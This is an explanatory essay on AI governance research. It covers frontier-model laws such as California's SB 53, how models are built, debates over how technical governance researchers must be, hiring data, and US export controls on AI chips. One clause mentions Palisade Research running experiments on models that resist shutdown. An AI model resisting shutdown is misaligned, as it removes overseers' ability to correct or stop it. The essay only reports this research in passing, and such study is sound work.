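# The Knowledge AI Governance and Policy Research Requires

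## What do AI governance researchers do, and where does technical knowledge enter?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and research on them. The research began with ethical principles. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper proposing a society-centred framework for the field, describes a review of 84 ethics guidelines that found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Scholars then turned to practical tools and to how governments divide authority over AI.

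AI governance researchers now have binding law to work on. California's act on frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. US federal safeguards are still mostly voluntary. Several bills in Congress would mandate audits and tests before release, but none has become law, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026).

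### The work and where people do it

Someone has to establish that a problem exists before anyone can regulate it. Nonprofits do much of this work. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Technical governance* lists Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, and Palisade Research, which runs experiments on hacking and on models that resist shutdown. Outsiders often have too little information to judge whether a problem exists. In the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) cited a Stanford index that scores developers on what they disclose. Developers averaged 89% on capabilities, 47% on risks, 31% on mitigations and 15% on the impacts of their systems. He added that developers may have little to report on impacts because nobody has a good way to measure them. If so, a disclosure law would yield little information about impacts until someone finds a way to measure them.

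Designing a policy means choosing an instrument, such as a ban, a registration duty or a duty to publish. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adopted an approach that a state-commissioned expert report had called "trust but verify". Companies write and publish their own plans for managing severe risks, and public bodies gain some means of checking them. Companies also design policy that would apply to others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took its own draft bill to Congress in 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models and let the government block the most dangerous releases. An AI developer that drafts such a bill has knowledge that few outsiders can match, and a stake in the outcome.

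Another job of governance research is to check whether a policy instrument can work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews policies that rely on controlling compute, the computing power that AI systems need, and identifies what each one assumes about the technology without demonstrating it. Bucknall gives the example of watermarking, which hides a machine-readable signal in AI output so that software can later recognise it. Policymakers promoted watermarking while engineers still doubted that a watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. Watermarks in text are especially fragile because anyone can reword the text. Chip export controls are another example. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips above a performance threshold. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying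 design but one specification lowered to fall below the threshold.

Once a policy is chosen, governments sometimes have outsiders draft part of it. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking, who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter over nine months, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

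Many decisions remain after a law passes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices California still faces under SB 53: which companies the policy should reach, how detailed their published plans should be, and how officials should sort incoming reports of AI incidents. Agencies can also fail to act. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. The true share may be higher, since agencies may have acted without documenting it, but an outside researcher has no way to tell.

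Regulators and third-party auditors check compliance. The auditors are private bodies with expertise that governments lack, and the best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. New York is also building public capacity. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state office that will register and oversee large developers, and an evaluation centre at Binghamton University that will help the office review the developers' safety plans.

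People move between these places. *Trust but Verify* had contributors from a think tank, universities, research nonprofits and an AI evaluation organisation. By the time it appeared, one contributor had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, and another had joined Anthropic.

### The life of a model

All of this work eventually refers to some stage in the making of a model. A model is essentially a very long list of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one small calculating unit in a network affects the next. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2, 1 and 4, and the weights on those connections are 0.5, −1 and 0.25. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, 1 − 1 + 1, to get 1. (Real networks add a further simple step.) The three multiplications and two additions make five floating-point operations,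 or 5 FLOP. FLOP is a count of total arithmetic, and a chip's speed is given in operations per second, or FLOP/s. A chip running at 10 FLOP/s would finish this calculation in half a second.

The difference between total operations and operations per second matters because rules use different measures. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total, a cutoff called a compute threshold. US export limits on chips start from the rate. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10^15 FLOP/s, a round number used for illustration, together they would perform 10^20 operations a second and reach 10^26 in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in half the time.

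The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages that come after a developer has bought or rented its chips. These stages overlap in practice.

Developers and contract workers first collect text, images and audio, remove duplicates, and try to filter out harmful or private material. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The software passes billions or trillions of examples through the model, measures the error in each output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, so a weight of 0.25 might become 0.26. The result is a base model, which contains broad information but is not yet suited to any particular use.

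In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, on an automatic check that the answer is correct. Between rounds of training, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, and continue training until the results meet their specifications.

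Deployment puts the model to use. The developer usually builds it into a larger system first. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. Filters that block harmful requests are often part of the system, so testing the model alone can give different results from testing the product. A developer may keep the weights and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter, in which case it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

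Inference means running the finished model, and it uses compute every time somebody asks a question. Reasoning models use much more because they generate intermediate steps before they answer. The report finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs. Anyone who writes a rule based on training compute has to account for that shift.

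Knowing the stages of model development also helps an analyst predict which ones a policy will affect. Restrictions on chips or training data affect pre-training most, because it uses the most of both. Data labelling takes a lot of human labour, so a change in wages or cross-border contract rules can affect it when a chip rule would not.

### Technical AI governance

The part of the field that works directly with such facts is called technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024; journal version 2025) defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The paper uses "technical" to refer to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical AI governance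 is therefore part of a wider field that also includes law, politics, economics and philosophy.

They describe three functions of this work. It can identify where governance is needed. For instance, someone who follows progress in video generation can forecast the risk from deepfakes and make the case for a response. It can inform a choice between options, such as a duty to register and a duty to disclose, when the better option depends on technical detail. It can also improve the options by providing the means to enforce a rule or comply with it. Their example is a reliable way to evaluate a model without access to its internals, which would let outside auditors check far more than they can now.

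Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems into a grid. The rows are six capacities a governing body might want: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning goals into technical requirements) and monitoring of the wider field. The columns are the things it might apply them to: data, compute, models and deployment. Verification applied to compute, for instance, includes confirming where a chip is. Reuel and colleagues also match problems to readers' backgrounds, directing cryptographers to problems in verification and access, and statisticians to assessment and to forecasts of the field's development. "Technical" here covers several kinds of expertise, and competence in one gives little assurance of competence in another.

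AI governance research differs from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what developers and users intend, more in purpose than in method. Reuel and colleagues leave out work that directly improves a system's safety, except where it supports governance. Their definition clearly covers a regulator running a test to check whether a developer has kept a promise, but it may not cover the developer running the same test to fix its model.

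Many of the tools they catalogue are hypothetical, and they do not claim that anyone can build them. Some could also do harm; hardware that reveals who is training a very large model could help a government spy on legitimate users. Other problems need mainly political solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper part in international decisions about it. People disagree about how much of the technical material a governance researcher must personally master, and 80,000 Hours thinks many roles demand less than applicants assume.

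Bucknall stresses that engineers and policymakers have to inform each other. Engineers can propose several ways to count the compute that goes into a model, and each will capture a different set of models. Only policymakers can decide whether to regulate a few developers or many, and once they have decided, the engineers have to revise the counting method accordingly.

### One sentence of law

A one-sentence rule might require developers to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Two existing laws come close. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments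 before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Drafters of either kind of rule have to decide what each word covers.

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold, though neither part would cross it alone. A drafter who knew only about pre-training would have missed this model. The choice of 10^26 also reflects a judgement about whom to burden, and the Legislature wrote that it wished to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and send the Legislature its recommendations. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before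 training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The definition of "developer" depends on financial accounts and corporate structure. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Engineers have little to add here. Lawyers would ask which companies count as affiliates, and economists would ask whether a firm could restructure to stay under the threshold.

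Deciding what counts as "releasing" a model raises both technical and legal questions. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. Without that exception, a company that lent its model to an outside tester would have released it. The definition also excludes a company's internal use of the model, though the model may already be writing code or operating other software there. SB 53 covers internal use separately, through regular summaries of risk assessments that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

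The meaning of "before" becomes unclear when a developer changes a model that is already on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the EU code as requiring a full risk management process before a significant update as well as before a first release. SB 53 covers a "substantially modified version" and leaves each large developer to explain in its published plan how it decides whether a modification is substantial. To assess such a plan, an official needs to know how much a short round of post-training can change a model's abilities.

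The EU text calls for testing with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This assumes that such protocols exist and measure what they are meant to measure, which is itself a research problem.

Deciding what counts as "dangerous" takes the widest mix of knowledge. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Courts will have to decide what "foreseeable" and "material" mean here, and the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries is a political choice. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. To apply that exclusion to biological weapons, a tester needs a biologist who knows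 what is already in the textbooks.

The sentence does not cover what happens when a model fails the test. SB 53's release clause requires developers to publish the results but sets no minimum score. Anthropic's draft bill would add a power to block release, which Congress would have to grant. Penalties matter too. New York's law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Doubting that the fine alone would delay a launch requires no knowledge of machine learning. California may go further. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

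## How technical does an AI governance researcher need to be?

Working out what one sentence of law would require took lawyers, economists, a biologist and engineers, and no one person has all of that training. People who work in AI governance disagree about how much engineering an individual researcher has to master. Some think very little. Others want many more people who can build and test things, or think the field is short of people who can explain technical matters to policy specialists and policy matters to technical specialists. Most of the published argument comes from people concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, so it may not apply to researchers who work on other subjects, such as discrimination or copyright.

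### The case for knowing a little

On the first view, a governance researcher does not need a technical background. The useful knowledge is how AI companies train, test and release models, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news. An introductory machine learning course teaches little of this. A researcher would learn more from friends who are engineers, or from working at an AI company for a while in any job. The researcher does need to be willing to look up a technical term before basing a policy on it, and to read slightly beyond a basic explanation.

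For example, someone who proposes to require watermarking should be able to explain what a watermark is for, and that engineers have no thoroughly tested method that works reliably. They can learn both things by reading a few papers, without having built a watermark. On this view, people go wrong when they use the word without knowing which methods exist or how often they fail.

For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke (2023) interviewed a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. Clarke concluded that a researcher definitely does not need a background in science or engineering, though it helps to be comfortable with probability, statistics and expected value. The interviews also suggested that junior researchers undervalue plain facts, such as how companies train their newest systems or how a government regulated cybersecurity.

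A person who only reads learns what other people have concluded, and those conclusions may answer a different question from the one a policy raises. In *Position*, a paper that calls for more technical work on AI governance, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) reported significant progress on watermarking but found it harder to detect AI-generated text, images, video or audio that carries no watermark. A watermarking rule therefore has a gap wherever a developer ignores it, even if nobody learns to remove watermarks. A researcher who stopped at "watermarks are unreliable" would miss this, and more reading would help only if they realised that detecting unwatermarked content was a separate question.

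Some of those who think technical training is unnecessary have had years of it. They already know what a training run or a test set is, and they may not notice how often they use that knowledge. Their experience is still good evidence of how engineering training compares with what governance work requires, but it is weaker evidence of how someone without that training would cope.

Sometimes there is no paper to read on a technical question. Clarke's example is how good decentralised training will get, where one model is trained across many distant sites instead of in one data centre. An organisation can hire an outside engineer to answer a well-defined question, but here someone first has to work out exactly what to ask. That takes technical expertise and strategic judgement in the same person, and Clarke found that such people were especially scarce.

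### The case for building

The second view starts from enforcement. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) argues that a rule or agreement on AI works only if someone can catch violators, and that governments will accept only enforcement methods that protect commercial and military secrets at a tolerable cost. Most such methods did not exist, so engineers would have to develop them. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a rough parallel, since it uses a wide range of equipment to check that countries comply with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

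The piece lists work for hardware engineers, security specialists and people who can recognise a hidden data centre from its heat. One expert in the area estimated that the equivalent of about 8 to 15 full-time workers were doing this kind of work in 2022 with a focus on especially large-scale risks. But the list also includes forecasting, which mostly means measuring and extending trends, and advising or funding other people's projects. These jobs require understanding engineering but not necessarily doing any.

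Reuel, Soder and colleagues offer more systematic evidence from a comparison of policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the tools available to researchers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report plans to train very large models, but at the time nobody had a method for verifying that such training was under way. The EU's AI Act expects the data behind high-risk systems to have "appropriate statistical properties" to limit bias, but researchers have no agreed way to turn fairness into a technical test. In cases like these, officials can't enforce the text until someone has done the research.

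Reuel, Soder and colleagues also want more experts inside government, and they use the Boeing 737 crashes to explain why. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk and did not get closer scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. The case is a good argument for understanding the particular system under review, but a weaker one for hiring people with technical degrees, because the officials who misjudged the software were engineers.

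The paper's figures on talent also need care. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65 percent went to companies, but the source dates from 2017. The figures leave out people with bachelor's and master's degrees, and they don't show how many PhDs a regulator would need. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference and called on AI researchers to take part in governance. Its audience and some of its contributors came from the group whose skills it recommends. But it rejects the idea that technology alone can solve the problem, and it asks for legal, political and social expertise as well.

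Even if the whole argument is right, it shows only that the field needs builders, not that every researcher has to be one. A lawyer who studies liability can ask a colleague whether a test works, as long as the lawyer can tell when to ask.

Technical people can also cause problems when they don't understand the context of their work. In a comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, one reader recalled that engineers designing the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, pursued more certainty than the parties needed politically. According to the reader, this let opponents portray the treaty's guarantees as weak, which held up the negotiations. Another commenter, a software engineer who had moved into AI policy, asked who would use the listed tools and for what. This commenter warned that powerful organisations may use technical people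 for their own aims, and said that a lot of conversation and translation has to happen before anyone can build anything.

### The case for translation

80,000 Hours centres its advice on translating technical ideas for policymakers. Most decision makers are capable generalists who need someone to explain, for example, why model weights are hard to secure or what a compute threshold means in practice. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that connecting engineers with policymakers is among the most useful skills in this work. It also says that people with a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington, and that one widely read analysis of a specific issue can establish someone as a credible voice.

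80,000 Hours sounds close to the first view but asks for a good deal more. It treats a quantitative background as the main prerequisite and expects people to be able to follow machine learning papers. It also lists programming, though it makes exceptions for applicants with other strong skills. These credentials are modest for an AI researcher, but a lawyer or political scientist would need several more years at university to get a computer science degree. For research on technical governance, as opposed to policy work, its guide lists many of the skills needed for AI safety research.

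The claim about credentials has little public evidence behind it. *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, written for 80,000 Hours shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act, bases it on conversations with unnamed experts who work in Washington. The article was trying to persuade technically trained readers to consider policy careers, so 80,000 Hours had a reason to stress how welcome they would be. The experts may well be right about demand, but an office can value a computer scientist because other people will trust what they say, whether or not they know the subject. A degree from ten years ago may have covered nothing about how companies train current models.

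Someone who explains technical papers to others also needs to be able to judge them, because a clear explanation of a flawed paper will pass on its mistakes.

### Reading, checking, calculating and building

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "technical" for four different abilities: reading technical work, checking its claims, calculating with its numbers, and building what it describes. Watermarking illustrates what each ability adds.

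Reading means understanding what a term refers to and what specialists currently believe about it. A reader can explain to a minister what a watermark is and knows that rewording the text can defeat it. People who write for the public, manage projects or bring different parties to agreement can often work at this depth. Clarke's list of skills for staff who build consensus inside AI companies includes understanding how the company makes decisions, strong social skills and professionalism, but no technical skills.

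Checking means testing whether a claim follows from the evidence offered for it. If a company says its watermark detector is 99 percent accurate, a checker asks how long the test passages were, whether anyone had reworded them first, and how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing. Regulators who review developers' reports need this ability, as do people who turn research into standards and those who decide which technical projects to fund. Reuel, Soder and colleagues note that officials without a good understanding of AI development will find it hard to scrutinise what developers tell them.

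Calculating means putting numbers into a proposal to see what it would do. In a simplified text watermark, for example, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before the model chooses each word, then nudges the model towards one of them. Ordinary writing takes about 50 percent of its words from the favoured half. Suppose watermarked writing takes 70 percent.

An ordinary passage of 200 words contains 100 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If a regulator allows the detector to wrongly flag only about one in a thousand ordinary passages, the cutoff must be about three standard deviations above the average, or about 122 favoured words. A watermarked passage averages 140, so the detector will nearly always catch it. But if a user rewords three quarters of the passage, the 50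 surviving words contribute about 35 favoured words and the 150 new words contribute about 75 by chance. The total of 110 is below the cutoff, so the detector misses the passage.

The same arithmetic shows that the detector can fail even when nobody tampers with the text. An unwatermarked social media post of 40 words has an expected count of 20 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the cutoff is about 30. A watermarked post averages only 28, and the detector would miss most of them. At that error rate, this method could not meet a legal requirement for reliable watermarks on short posts. Working this out takes school statistics and no programming. Analysts who choose compute thresholds, forecast AI progress or estimate the cost of a rule need to work at this depth, and Clarke's advice about probability and statistics fits them well.

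Building means writing the software that inserts and detects the watermark, then trying to break it. A builder could find out whether the nudging makes the text worse, or whether a new kind of rewording defeats a detector that should work in theory. People who run evaluations, secure model weights or design monitoring devices for chips have to build, as does anyone whose job is to establish that a tool exists before a law relies on it.

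A researcher can have one of these abilities without the others. An economist may calculate well and never write code, and the engineer who built the watermark may be unable to check a claim about chips.

AI systems that write code are also making it easier to build things. MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is poorly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. If the same is true in governance, a researcher with little training could soon produce a working watermark test and not notice that it measures the wrong thing, so checking would become more important. But some people may learn to check well only by building things, and they would still need that experience even if AI could write the code for them.

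### What employers ask for

Hiring records might reveal which of these abilities are scarce, but few such records exist. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring and training, found "close to zero" public information on the needs of governance organisations. The most comprehensive source it found was Clarke's post from 2023, and the review warns that the situation may have changed since. Newer, unpublished data pointed to a high need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. The review's author had been in the field for four months and was less certain about governance than about any other part of it.

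Newer surveys mostly report a shortage of policy experience. The 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know the field, and chiefs of staff. They said one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and that for roles outside technical research, a course or fellowship could teach a capable person enough about AI to be hired. In the MATS interviews, the main gap in governance was knowledge of policy and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. This finding rests on a small sample, since MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work.

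BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* combines hiring managers' answers into typical profiles. The "policy lead" has worked directly with government, has a strong network, and has turned complex technical research into clear memos. The profile doesn't require having built anything. BlueDot advertises its course for newcomers on the same page, and MATS also trains people for the field, so both have an interest in concluding that candidates lack something a programme could teach.

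A survey of skill shortages reflects who applies as well as what the job needs, so a shortage of policy experience does not show that technical knowledge matters less. If most applicants already understand machine learning, employers will report a lack of policy experience even if they would reject anyone who didn't understand machine learning.

Job advertisements show more directly what employers ask for. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI safety* (2026), by the same author as the review, analysed three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board up to March 2026. The board tags each posting with the main skills it requires. The postings cover AI safety and security as a whole, so many are not governance jobs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs, and subtracting them gives a separate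 figure for other public bodies.

| Employer | Postings | Policy | Research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All postings | 3,654 | 24% | 43% | 21% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% | 33% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 75% | 40% | 12% |
| Large AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% | 39% |

In the two public-sector rows, an institute that runs its own tests of models asked for software engineering in a third of its postings, while other public bodies asked for it in about an eighth. The institute's 45 postings for people with both research and engineering skills suggest that the 2022 estimate of 8 to 15 workers is out of date, although the two counts cover somewhat different work.

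Research and policy were the most common pair of tags, appearing together in 414 postings. But the tags don't show how much technical knowledge a policy analyst needs. They cover only the most important skills, so an employer whose posting is tagged "policy" may still expect applicants to read technical papers. They also don't show whether an applicant must be able to check a claim or only repeat it. The board includes only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers likely to do a lot of good, and many senior jobs are never posted on a public board.

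Statements from employers in Washington are similarly mixed. CSET's *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* summarises a roundtable on government hiring, where participants soon agreed that the government needs programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understand AI as well as people in technical roles. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, work that demonstrates knowledge of the subject often counts for more than a generic policy background, while time in government brings institutional knowledge and contacts that are hard to get elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepted experience in technology policy, law or computer science in its advertisement for AI policy fellows, *Research Fellow / Senior Fellow, Artificial Intelligence*. It presumably expects new fellows to learn some of the rest from their colleagues.

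## What must an export-control analyst know about chips?

An analyst of US export controls on AI chips mostly needs to read, check and calculate. The rules set numerical limits on the chips companies may sell to China, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has repeatedly made chips that fall just under them. To judge a rule, the analyst must know what its numbers measure, what else makes a chip useful, and which companies make each part of the chip.

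### What holds a chip back

A chip's performance can be limited by its arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth or its link speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch data from the memory beside it, usually measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Link speed is the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips. If any of the three is too low, the chip may be unable to make full use of the other two.

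A model with 40 billion weights, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up 40 GB. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to fetch all 40 GB from memory and do about 80 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, fetches 4,000 GB/s and can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the fetching takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.3. Nvidia's H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast but fetches only 3,350 GB/s, so it needs about 12 milliseconds per token and is slower than the H20 when serving a single user.

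The comparison changes when the chip serves many users at once, because it can fetch the weights once and apply them to all their requests. At about 37 users, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its fetching, and soon after, the H100 overtakes it. The H100 also reads long prompts faster, since a chip processes all the words of a prompt together. The example leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip also has to fetch, and real speeds fall short of advertised ones. Even so, whether the H20 is weak or strong depends on the job.

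Training processes large batches of text together, so its speed is usually limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic. Training also spreads one model across thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, and slow links between them leave chips idle. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by rearranging the work so that the chips exchange less.

### From design to finished chip

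Nvidia and AMD design chips but do not manufacture them. Designers rely on electronic design automation, software that simulates a circuit and turns it into manufacturing instructions. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Chinese technology company Huawei will find this software hard to replace because it depends on decades of industrial know-how, and because Huawei can't build on open-source programs the way it did when it lost access to Android. In May 2025 the US government began requiring licences to sell design software to China, but it dropped the requirement in July.

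Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese manufacturers work with older deep ultraviolet machines. In 2022 SMIC, the largest of them, produced chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which experts had thought it could not make. According to CSIS, SMIC did this by splitting each pattern into several simpler exposures. An analyst who treated a machine's normal resolution as a hard limit would have been wrong, though the extra steps raise costs and the chance of error.

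The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make certain advanced chips.

Factories called foundries turn the wafers into dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI dies, so a rule can restrict a Chinese chip designer through its manufacturer, provided the manufacturer knows who the customer is. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites reports that TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted dies for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must now presume that an advanced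 chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have specified evidence to the contrary. A November 2026 rule narrowed what counts as evidence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit next to the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) restricted exports of HBM to China. Reports of the plan had circulated since July, and RAND thinks Chinese buyers used those five months to stockpile enough HBM to supply domestic chip production for a while.

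Packaging companies join the processor die and the memory stacks into a finished product, so they can see how much silicon and memory it contains. A foundry making one die may not know this. The rules on foundries also apply to packaging companies.

A ban on finished chips takes effect at once but covers only products over the limit. A ban on chipmaking tools may take years to have much effect, because factories keep using the machines they already own, but it can hold back every later generation of chips.

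### What the rules measure

The limits on finished chips start from total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The current text counts multiply-accumulate steps and doubles them, because each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. The formula includes bit length because a chip can do short operations faster than long ones, so a raw count would be higher at low precision. GOMSA (2026), a customs broker that reproduces the text, includes the official example, in which a chip reaches a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

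The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20 does 296 trillion at 8 bits, which gives 296 × 8 = 2,368.

Performance density, which BIS added in 2023, is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The A100's die measures 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.0. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's but has far fewer working arithmetic units, so its density is 2.9.

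The table gives these values with Nvidia's figures for memory and links. They are for the versions that Nvidia mounts on its own server boards.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
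| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |

Copying a number from a specification sheet can give an analyst the wrong total processing performance (TPP) for a chip. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 at 16 bits, which would double its TPP to about 31,700. The advertised figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the rule does not count gains from sparsity.

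CSIS counts each H100 as 4 petaflops (4,000 trillion operations a second), its speed for 8-bit operations with sparsity. From this it calculates that the largest American AI companies had roughly 30 times the computing power that China was planning for its national network. The ratio would be about 7 for 16-bit operations without sparsity. CSIS doesn't give the bit length behind the Chinese target, so the true ratio could differ from both.

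### How the rules and the chips changed

Under rules the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored 4,800 or more on the measure now called TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 GB/s, kept the computing performance the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100 to make the H800.

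The condition on links made sense if slow links would make a chip unsuitable for training large models, but they did not hinder training enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on H800s, at a reported cost of $5.6 million, a figure commentators often misread. RAND says the H800 matched the H100's performance, which is true for arithmetic and memory, but its links were less than half as fast. RAND also says the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month, though the correction took a year.

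That correction was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS had received 43 sets of comments on the first rule. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and another said that the government did not fully understand commercial supply chains. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the calculation anyway, and said it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on new limits. Companies had also asked for more time before rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile tools and parts. The later HBM episode supports that answer, but putting rules into force quickly also means that BIS gets little expert criticism of them beforehand.

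The 2023 version dropped the condition on links and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a company could avoid the licence requirement by dividing an H100 into quarters, each with a TPP of 3,958, and leaving the customer to connect them. With the test, each quarter would need a licence because its density would still be 19.4. A lower tier covered chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

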